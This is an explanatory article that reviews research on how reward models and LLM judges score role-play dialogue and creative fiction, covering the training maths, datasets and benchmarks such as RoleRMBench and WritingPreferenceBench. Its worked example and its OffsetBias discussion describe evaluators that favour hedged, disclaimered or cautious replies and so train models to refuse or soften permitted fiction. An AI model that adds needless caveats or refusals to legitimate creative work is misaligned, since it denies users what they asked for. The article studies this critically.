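# Do reward models trained on assistant data misjudge role-play and fiction?

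## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to reply in character?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the reply. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores to train their models and to pick among a model's draft answers. Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a short program can check a sum or run the tests on a piece of code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses writing an engaging story as its example of a task that is harder to check, because people care about creativity, pace and plot, and no rule can easily verify any of them.

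Reward models therefore matter a good deal for fiction and for role-play, in which a user asks the language model to speak as a character. But most of them learned their standards from comparisons between a helpful assistant's answers to a user's question. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether those standards also suit fiction and role-play, and have reported that they often do not.

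### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains two replies to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Labellers only have to pick the better reply, not rate how good each one is. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and adjust the network until the chosen replies tend to score higher.

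The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of reply $A$ to prompt $x$. In the version that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

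The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then minimises a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\text{chosen})}\big) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the chosen reply's score rises above the rejected reply's, and it keeps growing as the chosen reply's score falls further below, so the pairs the model gets most wrong produce the strongest corrections.

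These formulas use only the differences between scores. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a given prompt would not change any predicted preference. So a 4 for a line of pirate dialogue and a 7 for a cake recipe do not, in theory, mean that the recipe is the better piece of work. The formulas also contain no term for helpfulness, honesty or length, so what the score measures depends on the labels and the underlying language model.

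### How the scores steer a language model

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), the account of an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

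Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. When $\beta$ is small, the language model can move a long way towards whatever the reward model overrates.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N replies, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, so an error in the scores affects only that answer, whereas reinforcement learning would train the error into the model.

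### Three kinds of evaluator

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which output a single number with no written reasoning. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write an assessment before it scores or picks a reply. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or rate replies. It does much the same job as a generative reward model, but without special training.

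On general benchmarks, evaluators that write out their reasons do not necessarily outperform reward models that output only a score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained such scalar models on 26 million preference pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, against 70.4% for GPT-4o and 70.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Both judges date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so the comparison shows only that a model can judge well without writing out its reasons.

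### Accuracy and chance

To test a reward model, researchers collect pairs of replies where they already know which one is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better reply higher. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scoring the worse reply slightly higher counts the same as scoring it five points higher.

Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Malik and colleagues set one good reply against three bad ones in most of their benchmark, which lowers this chance level to 25%. An accuracy of 40% is therefore worse than guessing on pairs but well above it on sets of four.

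The order in which an LLM judge reads two replies can sway its verdict. For their role-play benchmark for reward models, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025, *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*) gave the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. A judge that guessed both times would tie on half the pairs and be right on a quarter. Chance accuracy is therefore 25% if ties count as errors and 50% if they earn half a point.

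Benchmark accuracy also predicts a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results in best-of-16 selection. The link was weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Some top scorers gave worse results when they and the language model being trained had different starting points. For instance, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training a Tulu 3 model, although both descend from Llama 3.1.

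### What the training data reward

Three public datasets are often used to train open reward models. One is *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which contains 10,681 prompts with two replies each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations. At least three people rated every reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.94) and hardly at all with verbosity (0.06), so these annotators did not mistake length for quality.

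Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, false information lowers a reply's correctness rating, and a single curse word fails the separate safety check. But annotators could accept requests to impersonate a famous or imaginary person, and the top helpfulness rating was for replies that fully matched the spirit of the prompt. An annotator could therefore have rated a reply highly for helpfulness even if it lied and swore, as long as that suited the character. The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 samples and is stricter. Wang and colleagues filtered out profanity and harmful content. They also dropped samples on which annotators disagreed widely, partly because such tasks seemed too subjective, which plausibly removed more fiction than arithmetic.

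Skywork-Reward-Preference contains 81,973 pairs selected from existing sources (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). Of these, 59,539 come from Magpie, a collection of machine-written conversations labelled by another reward model. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics and 14% are coding. Creative writing accounts for 794 of them (1.33%) and role-playing for 330 (0.55%). Another 6,709 pairs concern safety, with the refusal as the chosen reply to harmful prompts and the rejected reply to harmless ones. A further 8,504 come from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter known biases, including a preference for longer replies.

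The Tulu 3 preference mixture is the largest of the three, with 271,409 pairs in the version for the smaller model. Its labels come from GPT-4o, which rated replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated reply became the rejected one. The honesty scale punishes needless hedging a little, since a correct but unsure answer gets 4 and a correct and confident one gets 5. It punishes confident error much more. Creative writing is exempt from the honesty rating, but the truthfulness rubric in *Tulu 3* has no such exemption and treats conflict with established knowledge as a hallucination. (The mixture does contain 19,890 "Persona" pairs, but there the persona is an imagined user who makes a request, and the language model still answers as an assistant.)

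The choice of training data affects which errors a reward model catches. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different datasets. Training on the Tulu data gave a score of 75.4% for spotting factual errors, compared with 62.5% for the Skywork data. For spotting off-topic answers, the Tulu data gave 76.2% and the Skywork data 92.3%.

### In character and out of character

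A persona prompt sets the character a model should play. An in-character reply keeps that character's identity, knowledge, voice and values. An out-of-character reply drops them, for instance by speaking as an AI assistant, adding a disclaimer or softening the character's nature. Ding and colleagues define role consistency similarly, as staying faithful to the character's identity, tone, behaviour and worldview even when the user tries to derail it. Their annotators had to rank a reply as worst if it dropped its persona or broke the character's setting for no reason in the story.

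When a model replies in character, it can legitimately say things that would be faults in an ordinary assistant reply. A villain may insult people, a spy may lie, and a medieval physician should know nothing about antibiotics. The user asked for fiction and knows it is fiction, so a lie from one character to another doesn't deceive the user.

Some limits apply whoever is speaking. Working instructions for a nerve agent are as dangerous in a pirate's accent as in plain prose, and encouragement to self-harm can hurt a real reader even when a fictional character says it. A reply can keep to these limits without breaking character, as when a smuggler says that bombs are not her trade. Ding and colleagues give credit to refusals made in the character's voice.

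OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), draws roughly the same line. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline, so a user's request can change either default. The bans on aiding illicit behaviour and on encouraging self-harm rank above user level. The two standards differ on profanity, which is an automatic safety failure under the HelpSteer2 guidelines even though a fictional character's swearing harms no one.

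### A worked example

Suppose a persona prompt describes Dessa Vorn, captain of a smuggling ship, who distrusts officials, speaks briefly and lies about her cargo. The user, playing a customs officer, asks what is in the hold. Reply A is "Grain. You've seen grain before." Reply B is 120 words long. It thanks the officer for the question, lists goods such a ship might carry, adds that the manifest may be incomplete, and closes with a reminder that smuggling is a crime and the scene is fictional.

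Say that human annotators choose A, and that a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.6. **These scores are invented**, as are the starting frequencies below. The predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

$$\sigma(2.6 - 1.2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.80,$$

which leaves 20% for the reply that people in fact chose. Had this pair been in the reward model's training data, its loss would have been 1.62, against 0.22 with the two scores the other way round, and training would have pushed the scores towards the human verdict. The trouble starts when the data held few pairs of this sort and developers use the scores as they stand.

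Suppose the language model writes replies like A 90% of the time and replies like B 10% of the time. Under best-of-16, 81% of batches contain at least one B ($1 - 0.9^{16}$), and a B is selected whenever there is one. The captain goes from being curt 90% of the time to being courteous 81% of the time, with no change to the language model.

Reinforcement learning does change it. At the optimum of the objective given earlier, each reply's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of B rise by a factor of $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, and the share of A falls from 90% to 35%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in most of the reinforcement learning runs by Malik and colleagues, the share of A falls almost to zero. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves the probabilities toward it, and over many such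 prompts the language model would learn to play every rogue as a polite assistant using the character's name.

The human label in this example is an assumption too. Ding and colleagues also count replies that halt the conversation among the worst, so a captain's reply that gives the officer nothing to respond to might deserve to lose the comparison.

Reply B is longer than reply A, more hedged, and out of character, so we can't tell from the 1.4-point gap which of these differences raised its score. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that reward models prefer verbose replies, that they prefer hedged replies, and that they prefer out-of-character replies. Here, a reward model "prefers" a reply if it gives that reply the higher score when people, judging by what the prompt asked for, would not. The claims can even conflict, since a flat refusal breaks character but is often the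 shortest reply.

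## How well do general reward models judge role-play dialogue?

Ding and colleagues published RoleRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on role-play, in December 2025. The best general reward models pick the better reply about 70% of the time, and several others do no better than chance. Results for LLM judges on role-play vary much more widely, from chance to near-perfect agreement with people, and much of that variation seems to come from how hard the comparisons are.

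### Building RoleRMBench

The dialogues come from four existing datasets. CoSER has 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books, along with plot summaries and the characters' inner thoughts. CharacterEval has 1,785 Chinese dialogues from novels and scripts. CharacterBench is bilingual and covers 3,956 characters. RoleMRC mixes role-play with instruction-following and has about 10,200 character profiles. Ding and colleagues used only the validation and test portions of these datasets.

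Where a dataset already contained preference pairs, the researchers kept its labels. Otherwise, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 to write alternative replies. The good reply started as a human author's line from a novel, film or television script, which DeepSeek reworded to make its style more like the machine-written reply's. Annotators disagreed on 14.2% of pairs before the rewording, partly because the human lines sometimes looked less polished, and on 2.8% afterwards.

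DeepSeek also did the first round of filtering, removing pairs that didn't fit the ability they were meant to test, such as a "scene transition" in which the scene never changes. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, then compared the remaining replies and settled disagreements by majority vote. Of 1,000 pairs in a reported sample, 713 passed the machine filter and 172 of those passed the human one. The machine filter probably removed few good pairs, since annotators who reviewed 150 of its rejects found only three worth considering.

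Both replies in a pair follow the same character profile and the same conversation, so the two dialogues differ only in the last message. The pairs cover seven abilities:

- **Narrative:** opening a scene, moving the plot along and working in the user's new ideas.
- **Multi-turn coherence:** remembering what happened earlier and not contradicting it.
- **Role consistency:** staying in character.
- **Instruction following:** doing what the user asks if it suits the character and story, and otherwise refusing in character.
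- **Scene transition:** moving smoothly between times and places.
- **Safety:** avoiding unsafe content without breaking the immersion.
- **Attractiveness:** holding the user's interest with expressive, emotionally rich language.

### Results by ability

The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of 12 of the 20 general-purpose models that Ding and colleagues tested. The GPT and Claude models served as LLM judges, and the others are scalar reward models. The average for GPT-5 mini comes from the public *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*.

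| Model | Average | Narrative | Multi-turn | Consistency | Instructions | Scenes | Safety | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 70.6 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 70.4 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 76.3 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.0 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.3 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 59.9 | 83.0 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 65.4 |
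| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 82.0 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 53.7 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 52.0 | 42.6 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
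| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 43.4 | 48.5 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 47.2 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 69.5 | 45.6 |

These figures are based on few pairs. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with sets of 54, 63, 71, 50, 66, 59 and 68 pairs (in column order), 431 in total. The sampling error is therefore roughly 12 percentage points either way for a single ability and 4 or 5 for an average. This means the order of the top seven models means little, and the two at 47% are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Some of the published averages also differ slightly from the mean of their seven columns. The columns for Skywork's Qwen3 model average 70.9%, not the published 70.1%, which would put it narrowly first.

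GPT-5's percentage on narrative corresponds to a score of 37.5 out of 54, so a tie evidently earned an LLM judge half a point. Chance is therefore 50% for the judges, as it is for the reward models. The judges had a small advantage, because each judged the pairs in two ways, by picking a winner and by rating each reply from 0 to 9, and Ding and colleagues reported whichever gave the higher accuracy.

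The 20 general models are least accurate on role consistency, averaging 58%, compared with 61% on narrative and about 66% on both instruction following and safety. None gets more than 70.4% of the consistency pairs right. These results only partly support Ding and colleagues' description of instruction following and safety as the most stable abilities and narrative as the one where accuracy falls most. The gap between role consistency and narrative could be noise, but staying in character appears to be at least as hard for these models to judge as storytelling. Instruction following is also far from stable, with accuracy ranging from 32% to 83% across models, the widest spread of the seven abilities.

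The 32% is the score of the OffsetBias model, which the Korean company NCSOFT trained on the bias-countering dataset of the same name. The model chose correctly in 41 of 59 safety pairs but in only 16 of 50 instruction-following pairs. A reward model that favoured caution everywhere would produce roughly this pattern, because it would score a character who steers away from danger higher than one who does as the user asks. But the scores can't confirm that explanation, since nobody has published how many of the rejected replies in the instruction-following pairs were refusals. Some weak models also don't share the pattern. QRM has almost the same average but gets only 43% of the safety pairs right.

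### Does training on correctness explain the scores?

Ding and colleagues conclude that reward models trained mainly on objective correctness do not generalize to dialogue that depends on a persona and its context. They report that the best open models score 10 to 15 points lower on such dialogue than on benchmarks of facts or safety.

The older Skywork models, which were trained on a lot of mathematics and very little role-play, score 52% to 54%, which fits this account. Training data can clearly make a large difference. The first Skywork model and its V2 successor both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the first scores 53.5% and the successor 64.2%. RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues trained from the same Llama model on a mixture that included role-play preferences, reaches 88.3%.

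But this explanation is incomplete, because other general reward models do much better. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, reaches 70%. Neither a later release date nor a larger size guarantees a better score. InternLM2's reward model dates from 2024 and scores highest among the general models, while GPT-5 does no better than the older GPT-4o. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, gets 58.5%. Testing the explanation properly would require varying the share of correctness pairs in the training data while holding the rest fixed, which Ding and colleagues did not do.

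The drop from general tasks to role-play also isn't universal. As a judge, GPT-4o scores about the same on RoleRMBench (69.1%) as it averaged on the seven general benchmarks in the Skywork developers' comparison. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and some have a lower chance level. But they suggest that GPT-4o is a mediocre judge of replies in general and no worse at judging role-play. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the RoleRMBench paper makes: some general reward models fail almost completely on role-play, while the better ones are right about seven times in ten.

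### What the benchmark can't tell us

RoleRMBench's most serious limit is its rule for keeping a pair of replies. Annotators compared the replies on role-play abilities and the five HelpSteer criteria, which include helpfulness and correctness. They kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. Read literally, this rule discards any pair in which the reply that suits the character is less helpful or less correct by ordinary standards, such as a smuggler's curt lie compared with a polite, informative answer. An assistant-style prior, the habit of scoring every reply as an assistant's, should cause the most errors on these pairs, so RoleRMBench may understate the problem.

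DeepSeek's rewording removed a clue to which reply a human had written, which makes the test fairer. But it may also have smoothed away some of the roughness that makes a character's voice distinctive, leaving the reward models to judge tidier dialogue than people write. Language also complicates the results, since one source is Chinese and another is bilingual. Two of the three best reward models build on Chinese base models, InternLM2 and Qwen3, but without separate scores for each language, we can't tell how much that helped them.

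Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is small, with one good and one bad reply per dialogue. They publish no breakdown of errors by hedging, disclaimers or out-of-character speech, so readers can tell from a score of 70% how often a reward model is wrong, but not why. They give no accuracy for human raters who weren't involved in labeling. The 2.8% disagreement among annotators suggests that people find the reworded pairs easy, though the same annotators set the labels.

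The leaderboard is open to new submissions, but in March 2026 it still listed only the models from the paper. The newest is GPT-5, from August 2025. Evidence on later models comes from studies of LLM judges, which researchers often use to grade role-play.

### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell which character is speaking, because a judge that can't do this can hardly say how well someone plays that character. The model is given two turns of dialogue and the profiles of four candidates, and has to pick who spoke the second turn. The test has 26,208 items from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which experts explain a topic to people at five levels of knowledge. The video items have five candidates instead of four. In the fictional dialogues, the wrong candidates are the characters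 whose profiles most resemble the speaker's.

In one item, Harry Potter silently wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply calls him "Harry" and warns that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron, the correct answer, 10%. Zhou and colleagues think the model focused on tone and missed the more obvious clue that Harry was thinking about Ron.

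Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, at 68.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. Guessing would give about 25%, and twenty students averaged 90.8%. Models trained to reason at length tended to do better. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for the similar-sized Qwen2.5-32B. Five worked examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the novels from 43.3% to 54.1%. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro scored 44.9% on the novels, but the version tuned to play characters scored 38.7%.

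The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks, because they did not answer the same questions. The students answered 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this choice conservative because the items are hard. They are hard for DeepSeek-R1, which would score zero on them by construction, but not necessarily for people. The models were tested on a set from which Zhou and colleagues had removed every item that Qwen-max, another language model, found easy. That cut more than 110,000 items to 28,565, so 68.8% is an accuracy on difficult cases. Some items are also faulty. In an example from *A Storm of Swords*, the answer key gives Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but Zhou and colleagues' own analysis concludes that it must be Tyrion.

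Skill at identifying speakers may also matter little for grading role-play, since the judge normally knows from the start which character the model is playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats GPT-4o by 21 points at identifying speakers but trails it by 4 on RoleRMBench. Comparing two models can't settle the question, but these results give no sign that a model better at identifying speakers is also better at judging replies.

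### How judges compare with people

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, tested more recent judges on whether a reply fits a personality. They used dialogues written to express one of the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists use to describe personality. In the easy test, the judge had to tell the right profile from its opposite, such as high from low agreeableness, and GPT-5.4 got 98.5% of pairs right. In the hard test, the mismatch was subtler, such as an extravert's line offered as an agreeable person's, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 78.9%. It ranked the true match above both near misses in only 44.6% of cases.

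Ties between coarse scores probably explain part of that last figure. Li and colleagues instead gave a much weaker open model, Qwen2.5, narrower questions about the reply's aims, its stance toward the listener and its style, and read off the probability it assigned to each answer. With this method, Qwen2.5 got 80.9% of the hard pairs right and ranked the true match first in 68.2% of cases. PandaLM, an older 7-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, scored about 48% on both the easy and hard pairs.

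Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that judges overrate fluent replies that are out of character. Their own hard test is consistent with this, because the wrong replies still make sense in context. But giving an agreeable character an extravert's line is a different fault from adding an assistant's disclaimer, so the result shows that judges miss fine differences of personality, not that they favour the assistant's voice.

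Researchers who check their judges against human raters usually report much better agreement. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people compare scripted and machine-written replies in a negotiation exercise. Most participants preferred the scripted reply in 20 of 23 turns, and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with the human ratings. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores on 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.88. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a study of role-play in literary settings, Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the majority of three human raters 90% to 100% of the time on the measures of character.

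These figures are higher than the 70% on RoleRMBench partly because the judges were comparing different things. *EvolvingWorld* compares whole models, including a small model before and after special training, and these can differ greatly. RoleRMBench compares two single replies in similar style. Results can vary widely even for the same judge. Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade models' role-play, citing earlier findings of 85% to 90% similarity to human ratings, but on their own pairs it agreed with the human label only 69% of the time. Newer judges are surely better too, but that can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.4's score dropped 20 points within one study when the wrong answers became subtler.

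A related test suggests that people still judge such cases better than automated judges do. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. Like role-play, this task requires fitting a reply to a person. On the same items, people recognized 94.4% of the replies that neglected a relevant preference, while the best automated judge recognized 63.9%.

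Some studies check judges only against each other. *MemRole* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored the paper's larger role-play model 11 to 13 points ahead of a rival, though they split over which of two closely matched models was better. Such agreement rules out the quirks of a single judge but not a bias that all three share. Researchers also can't count on judges agreeing on every role-play task. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.47 on role-play (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), even though their averaged scores closely followed the human rankings. *TRACE Bench* (2026) treats a judge's agreement with people as dependent on the task, the prompt and how the quality being judged is defined, and lists verbosity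 and style among the known sources of bias.

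## How well do general reward models judge fiction?

General reward models seem to do even worse on fiction than on role-play dialogue. On WritingPreferenceBench, where the task is to tell a creative text from a duller one, four scalar reward models average 52.7%, close to guessing. On StoryRMB, where the task is to pick the best of four stories, two Skywork models get about a third of the items right, and three other general reward models score below the 25% expected from guessing. The best LLM judges do clearly better than chance on both benchmarks, but many others don't.

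### Creative texts against dull ones

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize the better written of two texts when neither contains obvious mistakes. ByteDance's Seed team and M-A-P, a non-profit research community, released the benchmark in 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The benchmark has 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

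Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors sent these back for revision until both were satisfied. One prompt is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is used as a cupboard. Another is for a story in which someone confronts an upstairs neighbour about a strange noise at night and learns the sad reason for it. Twenty language models each wrote five texts per prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

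Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed or off topic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. The agreement rule is weak, since any three people who each pick a side produce a majority, but the one-point gap is stricter. Chosen English texts average 2.91 and rejected ones 1.60, so the annotators saw a substantial difference in quality.

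Some of that difference may still be objective. The annotators' criteria included following the prompt and writing correctly, and the description of a score of 1 mentions texts in the wrong language. At least half of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1 or 0. Any such faults that remained after filtering should have made the test easier for reward models trained on assistant data.

The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of all seven reward models and four of the 14 LLM judges on the whole benchmark and on two of its eight genres.

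| Model | Type | All, English | All, Chinese | Fiction, English | Fiction, Chinese | Role-playing, English | Role-playing, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 | 33.9 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
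| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 84.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 71.7 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 46.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Judge | 68.7 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 65.7 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Judge | 61.0 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 73.3 | 51.7 | 46.2 |
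| OpenAI o3 | Judge | 48.1 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 38.5 |

Averaged over both languages, the scalar reward models score 52.7% and the 14 judges 53.9%. The three generative reward models average about 65%. Ying and colleagues compare the first two averages with 81.8% for generative models, but that is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The weakest generative model gets only 50.3% of the Chinese pairs right, so writing out an assessment first doesn't guarantee a good verdict.

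The overall averages also cover much besides fiction. Nearly half of the benchmark's categories are things like résumés, product manuals, slogans and travel writing. On fiction alone, the scalar models average 45% in English and 54% in Chinese, and the judges average 53% and 66%. Thirteen of the 14 judges do better on the Chinese fiction than on the English. Ying and colleagues attribute differences between the languages to quirks of each model's training data, but a pattern that holds for models from so many companies more likely comes from the pairs, perhaps because the two stories in a Chinese pair differ more in quality.

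Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors. They compare the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, an older general benchmark. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than the presence of errors. Also, Nvidia built one of the four scalar models, AceMath-7B, to grade mathematics. A more direct test would be to put mistakes back into the rejected texts and see whether the same models detect them. Without that test, the results show that these models judge writing poorly, but not that they relied on detecting errors in other benchmarks.

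### The role-playing pairs

Scalar reward models do slightly worse on the role-playing genre than on the benchmark as a whole, averaging 47% in English and 50% in Chinese. The 14 judges average 50% in English and 47% in Chinese. Role-playing is the weakest English genre for four of the seven reward models, including the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 81.8% overall but 65.5% on role-playing.

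This looks like the difficulty with role-play that Ding and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak. The percentages suggest there were only 29 English pairs and 13 Chinese ones, too few to rank the models or to confirm that role-play is harder than other genres. The task also differs from RoleRMBench's, since a language model here writes a whole text from a single prompt rather than the next reply in a conversation.

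### Repeated scores and unequal lengths

The published data almost certainly contain a copying error, which affects how much weight these results can bear. In the revised version of *Beyond Correctness*, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the same English averages and standard deviations. Their English scores differ only for functional documents, at 48.0% and 49.0%, while their Chinese scores differ throughout. Such a close match is implausible because AceMath is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and Skywork is a general model almost four times as large. The WritingPreferenceBench project page also lists 46.8% in English for both.

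The error barely affects the overall average of 52.7%, which would move by only 1.25 points if one of the two models really scored ten points higher or lower in English. It matters more for claims about single models. Ying and colleagues write that three of the four scalar models fall below 50% in their weaker language, but their table shows only two, both because of the repeated English scores. The low average on English fiction also depends on those scores, since the other two scalar models average 56%. A comparison of model sizes that includes the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model shows little if its English results belong to a different model.

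The other problem concerns length. Ying and colleagues describe the texts in each pair as matched for length, but their own statistics show a large difference between chosen and rejected texts:

| Texts | Mean length (words) | Standard deviation | Median length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, chosen | 1,450 | 1,802 | 962 |
| English, rejected | 840 | 593 | 792 |
| Chinese, chosen | 1,874 | 1,968 | 1,341 |
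| Chinese, rejected | 1,458 | 1,311 | 1,219 |

The average chosen English text is 73% longer than the average rejected one. The medians differ by only 21%, because a minority of very long chosen texts pulls up the mean. Ying and colleagues take the wider spread in the lengths of chosen texts as a sign of creativity, arguing that good writing varies in length while mediocre writing is formulaic. They may be right, but the pairs still aren't matched for length.

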